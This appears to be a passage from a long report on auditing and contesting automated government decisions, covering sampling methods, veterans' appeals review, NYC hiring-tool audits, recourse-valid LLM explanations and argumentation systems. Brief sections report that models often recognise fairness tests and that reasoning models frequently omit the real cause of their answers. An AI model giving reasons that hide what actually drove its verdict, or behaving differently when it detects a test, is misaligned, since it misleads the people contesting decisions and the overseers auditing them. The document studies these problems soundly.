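Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the cases into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. HMRC could have checked 200 cases from Northern Ireland and 200 from everywhere else. It would have expected about 180 wrong flags in the Northern Irish sample and 119 in the other. Simply adding them up gives 75%, which is far too high, because Northern Ireland makes up half of the sample but only 3.5% of the cases. The correct estimate weights each stratum's error rate *p̂ₕ* by its true share of cases *Wₕ*:

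*p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ, with margin 1.96 × √[ Σ Wₕ² p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ) / nₕ ]*

This gives 61%, the actual figure. The margin for Northern Ireland falls from about 16 points to 4, while the overall margin grows from 4.8 points to 6.6. An auditor who cared only about the overall rate would sample mostly from large strata with a mix of right and wrong flags.

An audit can treat rare but severe harms as a separate stratum. If 500 of the 194,000 flags led to a prosecution, a random sample of 400 flags would include about one of them, but the agency could check all 500 in 83 hours.

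### Combining a few human checks with many machine labels

A second AI system could read all 194,000 flags cheaply, but nobody would know how far to trust it. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to measure the machine's bias and subtract it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

*θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ g(Wⱼ) + (1/L) Σ [ Zⱼ − λ g(Wⱼ) ]*

Here *g(W)* is the machine's label and *Z* is the human's. The sums run over *U* cases that only the machine has labelled and *L* cases that both have labelled. The number *λ* sets how much weight the machine's labels get, from none at 0 to full at 1.

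Suppose the machine marks 57% of the flags as wrong. A person checks a random 400 and finds 212 wrong (53%), while the machine marks 236 of the same 400 as wrong (59%). The machine therefore overstates the rate by six points, and with *λ* = 1 the corrected estimate is 57 − 6 = 51%. If the person and the machine disagree on 40 of the 400 cases, the margin is 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for the human checks alone.

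The method doesn't require an unbiased machine, but it saves work only if the machine's judgments usually match the human's. The table assumes that half of the flags are wrong, that the machine errs equally in both directions, and that the auditor picks the best *λ*.

| Machine agrees with the human | Margin with 400 human checks | Human checks needed for a 4.9-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 4.9 points | 400 |
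| 70% | 4.5 points | 336 |
| 80% | 3.9 points | 256 |
| 90% | 2.9 points | 144 |
| 95% | 2.1 points | 76 |

The top row shows that when the machine's predictions carry no information, using them does not lower the required sample size. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proves this in general, since its sample-size formulas then reduce to the classical ones.

The saving can also disappear if the auditors have already used the machine's labels to design the sample. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had several AI systems sort 121,070 descriptions of grants to American universities into research and other purposes. With a simple random sample of human readings, the machine predictions cut the variance sevenfold. But the actual sample was already stratified by the systems' votes, and there the predictions narrowed the range by only 3%.

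### How checkers find the truth

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. It assumes that the checkers are always right. If they miss a share *m* of the wrong flags and object to a share *k* of the correct ones, then a true error rate *w* will appear as

*w(1 − m) + (1 − w)k*

Checkers who miss two-thirds of the wrong flags and never object to a correct one would report that 17% of flags are wrong instead of 51%, with a margin of error of only 3.7 points. Checking more cases would shrink that margin but would not reduce the underestimate.

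Checkers who read only the agency's file will miss cases like that of the mother from Belfast, so they need to contact the people in the sample. A sample of 400 is small enough for phone calls or even home visits. If checkers treated silence as guilt, as HMRC did when claimants didn't reply, they would miss some of the errors the audit is meant to find.

Auditors also need time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for a debt collector, nearly always because the debtor never responded. The auditors, law students with written guidelines, spent 14 minutes on a case, compared with about four for court attorneys. Three of them read each case separately, and the majority decided. They found that the court should have refused judgment outright in 4% of cases and awarded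 less in 10%. The 4% is based on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so that range corresponds to roughly 600 to 2,400 judgments a year.

Even careful readers disagree. Koomullil's three human readers gave the same answer on 77% of the sampled descriptions, and changing the reader changed the estimated total by 2.7 times the sampling interval. An audit of judgments about what people wrote would probably have the same problem, so the auditors should publish how often their checkers disagreed.

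Existing records are a poor substitute for checking. When Farahat's model seemed to have wrongly called a job remote, the text of the posting usually showed that the model was right and the employer had filled in a field incorrectly. Checkers should also not see information that could sway them. When a reader could see the salary, the reader's job labels followed pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden, though Farahat calls this result suggestive. Checkers reviewing people's cases should therefore not see the original flag until they have reached a view.

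Sometimes nobody can find out afterwards whether a decision was correct. For example, a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to a random few of the people it would normally reject.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly chose 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review. A team of attorneys looked for legal errors and sent a memo to the judge, who could fix the draft before it went to the veteran. This was one of the longest-running sampling programmes in American government, and researchers have tested whether it worked.

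Because cases were selected at random, reviewed and unreviewed cases should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared them using data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the Board had used the programme to reassure Congress. One of the four researchers had run the Board's quality review office.

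The programme was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the Board's published accuracy rate. These purposes conflicted because every error the attorneys recorded lowered that rate. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, says the Board reported accuracy of 91–95%. In the same decisions, the court above the Board found defective reasoning six times as often as the Board's attorneys did. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters. Those veterans had chosen to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for all decisions, but it is hard to reconcile with the accuracy the Board reported.

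In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies to consider quality assurance systems. It also advised them to protect reviewers' independence and disclose how the systems work, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022). The Board had made limited progress by the time Curda testified. Its attorneys counted only errors they considered "undebatable", judges could ignore their memos, and nobody tracked whether a judge had fixed an error before the decision went out. The Board had also lost the original error counts for two of the four years under review.

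In the 2022 fiscal year, the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled decisions under the Board's newer procedure. Curda estimates that 1,620 to 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions contained errors. Judges had the chance to correct the 144, but the programme had no way to find the errors in decisions it didn't sample.

The Social Security Administration samples its benefit decisions at random and uses the results to guide training, according to Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) in *The New Due Process*. They argue that courts handling large numbers of cases should take on a similar duty to monitor and correct their own errors, but should still hold hearings, because even excellent quality control doesn't give people the dignity of being heard.

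### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to Local Law 144, says employers may not use such software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

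These audits don't measure wrong judgments. They compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

*impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group*

A common American rule of thumb divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A tool that picked 20% of every group by lottery would score a perfect 1.0 while rejecting most of the qualified applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits cover only race and gender. Those audits would not have caught a personality test that screened out Kyle Behm and others with bipolar disorder.

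Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called it "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They found 17 cases of possible non-compliance among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance blog. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

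Both the Board's experience and the gap between one and 17 are good reasons to let outsiders check. Someone outside the institution should also draw the sample, after the judgments are final, so that staff can't take extra care over the cases they expect auditors to see. The institution should not be able to discard an unwelcome sample and draw another.

### Testing language models on invented people

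Researchers who audit language models often test them on invented people because real files are private. For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files were identical except for names that suggested race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

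This is encouraging, but it has limits like those of a clean sample. In ranking tasks for hiring, the study could rule out a penalty as large as one reported earlier, but it could not do so for lending or triage. The models also recognised the obvious tests. When later asked what such a request was for, they volunteered 89% of the time that it was a fairness or bias test. In less obvious tests, the advantage a candidate got from being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference the study measured, though the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. The study tested whether names changed the judgments, so a model could pass while misjudging every group equally.

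Invented files can also make a system look better than it is. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) used 300 CVs written by a language model to test a tool that sorts academics' CVs. They then noticed that the model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates, so sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best at the top. In a new set written to a common length, counting mentions of the publication venues named in the job advertisement separated the candidates almost perfectly. A random sample of real decisions avoids these problems, but someone then has to establish the truth about each person.

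### Finding the people behind the percentage

Auditing a sample gives an estimate of how many people a system has misjudged but identifies only those in the sample. The imaginary agency's audit would clear 204 people and leave about 98,800 others wrongly flagged, with no way to tell them apart from the 95,000 whose flags are correct. None of them could use the 51% figure to prove their innocence, but it would be a strong reason for someone to look at their files.

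The 204 wrong flags may share a feature that the agency can search for. Suppose 102 of them have recent payroll records that contradict the flag, while only four of the 196 correct flags do. A search of all 194,000 flags for such records would then find about 51,000, of which about 49,000 would be wrong. The agency could clear all 51,000 at once, though this would also let off about 2,000 people it had flagged correctly. HMRC did something similar when it used payroll records to restore payments automatically.

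Software can also rank the remaining cases for review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, changes each applicant's protected traits, such as race and sex, to those of the favoured group and scores the application again. On census records standing in for job applications, reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most found 55% of the harmed people. But Barach counts someone as harmed if the same change reverses the decision, so the good result follows partly from the definition. The method would not find errors such as a wrong record or a misread sentence.

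*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a language model that searches food-aid files for mistakes. The simulation assumes that 80% of the model's alerts are correct, that each takes five minutes to review, and that staff fix 80% of the real errors they review. At those rates, each corrected error would take about eight minutes of staff time. The researchers generated the alerts by altering records of known errors, so the results don't show that a real model would perform this well.

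### Rules that act on a bad result

The Board's attorneys can only send memos, and Local Law 144 doesn't set a score below which an employer must stop using a tool. If HMRC had committed beforehand to a limit of 20% wrong flags, the 39% in its pilot would have stopped the suspensions. An institution should therefore decide the error limit, and what happens if the system exceeds it, before anyone sees the data.

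The rule also has to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt when the sample result is uncertain. Suppose the limit for wrong flags is 10% and checkers find that 15% of sampled flags are wrong.

| Flags checked | Range for the true rate | Suspend only if the whole range is above 10% | Continue only if the whole range is below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% to 22% | Continues | Suspended |
| 400 | 11.5% to 18.5% | Suspended | Suspended |

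Under the rule in the third column, an agency can keep a bad system running by checking very few cases. The rule in the last column gives the agency a reason to check more, and seems better when a flag cuts off someone's income. The agency will sometimes have to suspend a good system because the sample was too small, but it can fix that by checking more cases.

During a suspension, the agency could keep flagging people but continue their payments until a person has checked the case. Some of the 95,000 people it flagged correctly would be paid for longer, and the agency may not recover all of the money.

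Raising the threshold is a milder response, and a sample stratified by score shows what it would achieve. Suppose the agency divides its flags into four equal bands, from the lowest scores to the highest, and finds that 80%, 60%, 40% and 24% are wrong. Dropping the two lowest bands would clear about 68,000 innocent people and let off 29,000 guilty ones, and 32% of the remaining flags would still be wrong. The agency would have to apply the new threshold to past flags as well, or the people it had already misjudged would gain nothing.

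If no pattern or threshold separates the wrong flags from the right ones, the agency can still reopen every case that the same version of the system has flagged since its last acceptable audit. Reopening the full 194,000 would take about twenty staff a year.

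## AI systems that show their evidence

An agency that has to reopen 194,000 cases will work faster if each flag comes with its evidence, and a person who wants to contest a flag needs that evidence too. Language models can now write an explanation for every case at very little cost, but many of these explanations are true and still don't help the person who receives them.

### A true reason that doesn't help

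*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States that has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either is enough for a refusal. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would then be refused because of the home.

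Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. A student refused one kind of grant, for example, doesn't get recourse by applying for another. The definition was written for algorithmic recourse, but it also applies to contesting a decision. Even if the family proved that the agency had miscounted its assets, the agency would still refuse the family because of the home.

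A "reason" here is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal. For food assistance, one such set is studying at least half-time and having no student exemption, and changing either fact removes the reason. If *R₁*, …, *Rₖ* are all the reasons for a refusal and *C* is the set of changeable facts the explanation cites, the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

*C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i*

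The cited facts must include at least one from every reason. The housing refusal has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses {home}. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason.

Arunkumar V checked every possible combination of facts in seven sets of rules. Four control access to documents, code or computing clusters, and three decide eligibility for American food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, at least 95% of the time citing only one failed to give recourse. In the seventh, which governs access to shared code, the reasons all involve the person's role in the project, so citing any one was enough. Rare and common combinations count equally in these figures, so they don't show how many real applicants face several reasons at once.

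### How 20 language models explained refusals

Arunkumar V then had 20 language models explain refusals under these rules, producing 141,750 explanations. Each model saw the request, the decision and the rules, and answered every prompt five times. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. On 200 explanations that Arunkumar V also labelled by hand, the automated verdict matched the manual one 95% of the time.

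For refusals with more than one reason, smaller models (8 to 21 billion parameters) gave recourse-valid explanations 23% to 70% of the time. The five frontier models did so 92% to 99% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scoring highest. Turning on extended reasoning raised the rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. All groups did worse as the number of reasons grew.

| Independent reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models asked to name every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
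|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The frontier models ran at low reasoning effort. At high effort on the hardest cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 93% and GPT-6 Luna 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

Explanations are usually checked by asking whether their reasons are correct, but this failed to catch the problem when a refusal had several reasons. Arunkumar V scored each check by how often it would rank a recourse-valid explanation (one that would get the person accepted if they acted on it) above an invalid one. Guessing scores 0.50. Checking whether small models had cited a true reason scored 0.93 for refusals with a single reason. The same check across all 20 models scored 0.49 for refusals with several. Of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete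 reason, 37% would have left the person refused.

Language models that judged the explanations had the same difficulty. Three models each rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly when asked whether the reasons were correct, and their ratings scored 0.56 to 0.62. When they were asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but the weakest of the three scored only 0.67. An agency that tests its letters should therefore ask whether a request would succeed after the person makes the changes the letter names.

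An agency that runs on written rules can do better still by having software compute every reason for a refusal and giving the list to the model. Three small models that received the list averaged 95%. Telling a model to name every rule that caused the refusal also helped, raising the weaker open models' scores by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking it to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference. Hiding the rules helped some small models and hurt others, but it cut the strongest open model's score on public housing from 100% to 15%. Any agency whose chatbot explains decisions made by a system the chatbot can't inspect could face the same problem.

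Recourse validity is also a generous measure, because an explanation counts as valid if some change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never mentions. When 13 models wrote to the applicant and a program made exactly the changes they proposed, the request succeeded between 8% and 56% of the time.

Listing every reason for a refusal could help people cheat. Arunkumar V accepts this for computer access, where an intruder could use each refusal to learn more about the defences, but argues that for benefits the greater harm is to applicants who fix one problem and are then refused for another. This seems right for public housing, since the rules are published anyway. It is less clear for a fraud screen with a secret threshold, where an agency might reasonably describe the evidence against a person without revealing how much would have triggered a flag.

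Sometimes no advice can help, because one of the reasons for the refusal is a fact the applicant can't change, such as citizenship. In the three benefit systems, this was true of 45% to 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons. An honest agency would say so in its letter, and the applicant could still contest the refusal if the agency had recorded the fact wrongly.

### A record built for a challenge

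Software can list every reason for a decision that follows written rules, but not for a language model's assessment of a file, so the person assessed needs a record of what the model relied on.

In January 2024, a workshop of American officials, technologists and advocates discussed how to design government systems that people can challenge. The organisers published 17 recommendations, set out in full in *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024). They want agencies to consider whether people could challenge an automated system when first deciding whether to use it, and to keep the option of abandoning one that people can't effectively challenge. According to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter article on the same event, one participant with severe disabilities described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's automated assessment of her care needs. The recommendations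 were based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and on the constitutional right to due process, which still applies.

A record that puts the main ideas into practice could have six parts:

- Claim: a single statement that someone could prove false, such as "the applicant's net assets exceed $100,000".
- Passage: the exact words that support the claim, with the surrounding sentences, the source and the date.
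- Standard: the rule the agency applied, and whether this claim is enough for a refusal by itself.
- Answer: a space beside each claim where the person can accept it, dispute it or add a missing fact.
- Second decision: a ruling on each disputed claim by a judge who took no part in the first decision.
- Version: the model, instructions, settings and documents as they stood on the day.

Before the agency sends the record, ordinary software searches the stored document for the quoted words. If the model has invented or altered a quotation, the search fails and a member of staff has to correct the record. The check takes very little computing, but it proves only that the quoted words are in the document. A model could quote "lived with him" from the sentence "I never lived with him", so the record needs to include the surrounding text. The software also can't tell whether the document concerns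 the right person.

Some claims rest on something missing from the records, so there is no passage to quote. HMRC flagged the mother from Belfast because its data contained no return journey. For a claim like this, the agency should list every source it searched and the dates each one covered. She could then have seen that the search covered flights but not the land border.

An AI system should treat the standard it applies as carefully as the evidence. Landau and colleagues give the example of a programme that pays for care if it is a "medical necessity". The software may consider five factors, but the law doesn't say these are the only ones, so the person must be able to raise others with the reviewer. The record should therefore have room for facts that don't relate to any of the listed claims, such as the nurse's twenty years of repayments in Manila.

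Landau and colleagues also insist that an agency be able to reproduce a challenged decision, getting the same output from the same inputs. This is easy with a fixed formula, but a language model may pick its words partly at random. The agency should therefore save the original output and, when replaying the case, run the model many times and report how often it reaches the same verdict. An agency that rents its model also needs a contract that keeps the old version available until the appeal period ends.

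Most of this evidence can be disclosed without exposing vendors' trade secrets, because the passages come from the person's own file and the standard should be public. Replaying a case requires the model, but the agency or an independent examiner can do that without giving anyone a copy. Landau and colleagues propose using government contracts to stop vendors from blocking challenges by invoking secrecy. An agency has the most power to demand such terms before it signs the contract.

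### An invented refusal and a successful challenge

The case below is invented. A housing agency uses a language model to read applications and refuses Maria Alvarez on two grounds.

| | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Her net assets exceed $100,000 | She owns a home she could live in |
| Passage | "Closing balance: $112,400" | "Owner: Maria Alvarez, 14 Elm Street" |
| Source and date | Her bank statement, 3 March 2026 | County property register, 9 March 2026 |
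| Standard | Net assets over $100,000 bar admission | Owning a suitable home bars admission |
| Enough for refusal by itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Her answer | The bank credited $41,000 by mistake and took it back on 6 March; new statement attached | The owner is someone else with the same name; letter from the county attached |
| Second decision | Claim rejected: her assets are $71,400 | Claim rejected: the owner's date of birth is different |

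The software confirms that both quotations appear in the stored documents, but the first is out of date and the second is about someone else. A caseworker who had no part in the refusal reads the claims and the applicant's answers before seeing the model's verdict, rejects both claims and admits her. The agency then runs the saved version of the model on the corrected file 20 times. The model approves her every time, which suggests that the wrong data alone caused the refusal.

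The fifth row matters most to Maria. If a letter had given only the first reason, she would have sent the new bank statement and waited, and the agency would have refused her again because of the other woman's house. From the record, she knows that she has to rebut both claims.

Her challenge also raises a privacy problem, because it depends on information about the other Maria Alvarez. The county can solve this by confirming that the dates of birth differ without disclosing the owner's. A tip from a neighbour is harder to handle, since the wording alone may reveal the sender. The agency could withhold the name and summarise the tip, but people can't properly answer evidence they haven't seen. It would be fairer to use the tip only as a reason to look for other evidence, and to base any refusal on what the agency finds and can disclose.

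Making the second decision takes more work than producing the record. If 30% of the 194,000 people the imaginary agency flagged answered and each case took fifteen minutes, the work would occupy about nine staff for a year. Many cases would take less time because the person disputes only one of several claims.

### Whether the cited passage caused the verdict

A record can quote genuine passages and apply the right standard without showing why the model decided as it did. A language model explains its verdict by producing likely text, and the reasons it gives aren't guaranteed to match the process behind that verdict. For example, a model that rejected an applicant because of her foreign name could cite her bank balance instead. Such an explanation is plausible but not faithful, because it doesn't give the actual reason for the rejection.

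In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

More recent research reviewed by Arunkumar V supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Matton and colleagues found that the concepts a model names can differ from those that change its answer. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that the reasons in models' written explanations are mostly not enough to produce the models' own answers. Recourse validity is a separate measure from what these studies tested. A model that explains another system's refusal can report the rules accurately but omit the one that matters.

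The simplest test of a cited passage is to delete it, run the model again and see whether the verdict changes. Since the output may vary by chance, the tester should run each version of the file perhaps 20 times. Deleting Maria's bank statement may also lead the model to refuse her for not having one, so it is often better to replace the passage with a harmless one, such as a statement that shows $40,000.

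Pawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing one cited factor alters a model's decision. Arunkumar V points out that this test can mislead when several reasons apply. Suppose the model refuses Maria's original application in all 20 runs. If the tester replaces only her bank statement with a harmless one, the model still refuses her every time because of the house. If the tester removes only the house, the model also refuses her every time, so neither passage seems to matter. If changing both cuts the refusals to one in 20, the two passages together explain the verdict.

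If the model still refused her in 18 of 20 runs after both changes, something else in the file would be causing the refusals, and the record would be misleading. Changing all the cited passages at once is therefore the most useful version of the test. Trying every combination takes three changed files for two passages but 1,023 for ten. Changing each of the ten separately and then all of them together takes 11.

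Testing a case like Maria's takes 80 runs, with 20 on the original file and 20 on each of the three changed files. At an assumed price of one cent a run, testing all 194,000 flags would cost about $155,000, while testing an audit sample of 400 would cost $320. The sample would be enough to show whether the system's records are generally faithful. The agency could then test individual cases only when someone challenges them.

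Even a passage that passes the test may have influenced the model for a bad reason. For example, deleting a line about parental leave might reverse a loan refusal. That would show that the line affected the decision, but not whether the model treated it as a gap in income or as a sign that the applicant was a mother.

The agency could make up for some of this uncertainty by committing to overturn any refusal whose recorded reasons are wrong or insufficient, whatever actually caused the refusal. American courts apply a similar rule to federal agencies. Since the *Chenery* cases of the 1940s, they have judged an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, not by better ones invented later. Under such a rule, Maria wouldn't have to find out what happened inside the model. Faithfulness, meaning whether the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the decision, would still matter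 for discrimination, because a model that rejects people for their race could cite a real but minor fault in each file, and every record would look sound.

### Systems that people can argue with

Another approach is to calculate the verdict from arguments, so that the same arguments also explain it. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a contestable system needs an explanation, a way for the person to give grounds for a challenge, the ability to correct itself, and some form of exchange between the two sides.

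One example is a lender that approves people with continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. If an applicant learns only that "career breaks" counted against her, she can check whether the breaks are recorded correctly. If she sees the rule, she can also object that it penalises parental leave. A bank manager or regulator who sees the rule can ask the lender to change it for everyone.

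Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system of this kind. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and may add further arguments for and against those. It then gives each argument a score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is. From there, a fixed formula takes over. It first combines the scores *v₁*, …, *vₙ* of all the arguments on one side:

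*V = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)*

If *V₊* is the total for the claim, *V₋* the total against it and *v₀* the claim's starting score, the final strength is

*v₀ + (1 − v₀)(V₊ − V₋)* if *V₊ ≥ V₋*, and *v₀ − v₀(V₋ − V₊)* otherwise.

The system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

The teacher who quoted an extremist to criticise him is an example, here with invented scores. The claim that she endorses the speech starts at 0.5. The argument for it, that she posted the line in full, scores 0.8. The argument against it, that she teaches about extremism, scores 0.3. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the system flags her. She then adds a second argument against it, that her next post calls the speech vile, which scores 0.9. The combined score against the claim rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.93, the result falls to about 0.44, and the system removes the flag.

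In a real example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a true claim because of a fallacious argument with a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 reversed the verdict. They also proved that challenging a claim by strengthening an argument against it never makes the claim stronger. But this makes no difference if another argument against the claim already has a score of 1, because the total on that side can't rise any further.

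The system was about as accurate as ordinary prompting. On medical exam claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly and 83% in the best argument-based version. But in that version the model also chose each claim's starting score, which the arguments don't explain. When every claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments determined the result, accuracy fell to between 74% and 76%. Some of the accuracy therefore came from a judgment that nobody could inspect. Although the formula is transparent, nobody can inspect why the model scored an argument 0.9 rather than 0.6 either.

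*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turned the method into a public website. Users can add arguments, upload documents and move a slider to change any argument's score. The site limits the generated arguments to two layers to avoid overwhelming people. The slider is useful for someone who wants advice, but a person contesting a flag could use it to clear herself, so in a real dispute the second judge would have to set the scores.

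The formula also rewards repetition. If the teacher had no second post to point to, she could add ten weak arguments that score 0.2 each. The total against the claim would be about 0.92, and the system would clear her as before. A reviewer should therefore merge arguments that make the same point, and give a new fact a high score only if there is evidence for it.

Skilful argument may also sway the language model that does the scoring. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to measure this, by giving AI judges the same case with arguments from more and less convincing advocates. If the verdict changes with the advocate, people who can pay for a better advocate have an advantage. Human judges can be persuaded too, but with an AI judge, someone can privately test many versions of an argument and submit the one that works. Landau and colleagues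 also mention the risk of "out-of-control" contestability, in which bots flood an agency with submissions. Requiring a document for each disputed fact would discourage this, but it would also exclude honest people who have no documents.

In medicine, the person who argues with the system would usually be a doctor. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes a physician who adds that a patient can't safely take a drug. A separate program then recalculates the advice. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents a system that reuses such corrections. It reads clinical guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and prepares general arguments for and against each treatment, with conditions that determine which patients each argument applies to. When someone corrects an argument, the change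 carries over to every later patient who meets its conditions. One correction, based on a single case, substantially improved the system's recommendations. A mistaken correction would also carry over, so someone with the right expertise should approve each one.

### Scoring how contestable a system is

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system lets people challenge it. An assessor rates eight properties, divides each rating by its maximum and adds the results using fixed weights:

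*score = Σ λₚ × (rating / maximum rating)*

They illustrate it with a hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays. Clinicians can challenge its findings, but patients can't.

| Property | Weight *λₚ* | What earns full marks | X-ray system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that is explainable by design | 1 of 2 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | End users can contest decisions | 1 of 2 |
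| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed logs that users and auditors can see | 6 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | Any mechanism against harmful decisions | 1 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Regular updates in response to feedback | 1 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent external audit | 1 of 2 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten features, such as free appeals and clear deadlines | 2 of 10 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top marks from users on ten statements | 25 of 50 |

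The X-ray system scores 0.551. The printed totals for two other examples are wrong. The credit scorer's components add up to 0.513, not 0.44, and the news recommender's add up to 0.376, not 0.32.

The list is a useful checklist, especially the ten features under ease of contestation, which include support in several languages and published success rates. The total is less useful because strength in one area can offset complete failure in another. A system that let nobody contest anything would lose only the marks for openness and ease, and could still score 0.81. It would be better to require openness before giving a system any score.

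The score also leaves out how often challenges succeed. Moreira and colleagues include this in a separate formula, which uses the success rate of the group that fares worst. Adding that rate to the score would be valuable, because a system that works well for confident people with lawyers could still fail everyone else. But a success rate, like an overturn rate, means little without an audit.

### Tests with real people

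Most of this work has not yet involved people contesting decisions about themselves. Leofante and colleagues wrote a position paper and leave the evidence to future research. Freedman and colleagues tested accuracy on 1,500 claims and planned to evaluate the system with people later, and the paper on the public website reports no user study. Moreira and colleagues scored their three examples themselves. The readers in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* were language models too. When an explanation gave only one of several reasons, at most 4% of the changes they chose would have addressed every reason. When it gave every reason, they succeeded between 11% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

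The studies that did involve people covered narrower questions. Leofante and colleagues cite Yurrita and colleagues (2023), who found that being able to contest a decision affected how fair people thought it was. Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), whom Arunkumar V cites, gave people refusals with a single reason. Reason codes like those in American credit notices helped people get a different result as often as counterfactual explanations did. That is encouraging for simple notices, but language models did worst on refusals with several reasons.

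An agency could test the challengeable record by sending it to a random half of the people it flags and an ordinary letter to the rest. An independent check of each case would establish who was wrongly flagged, and the agency would then compare the share of those people in each group who got the flag reversed. If 30% succeed with the ordinary letter, the trial would need about 350 wrongly flagged people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. The imaginary agency wrongly flags 99,000 people a year, so it could find enough of them within a few days.

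## Correcting the same error for thousands of people

A trial like that would show whether a better record helps people win their own cases. But even a good appeals process is a poor remedy when a system has misjudged thousands of people for the same reason.

When an agency applies a faulty rule to everyone, it repeats the same mistake in thousands of files, and most of the people affected will never appeal. Correcting a single file, which is enough when a clerk misreads one payslip, does not fix the others. The agency has to stop using the rule and redo every decision that depended on it, whether or not the person objected.

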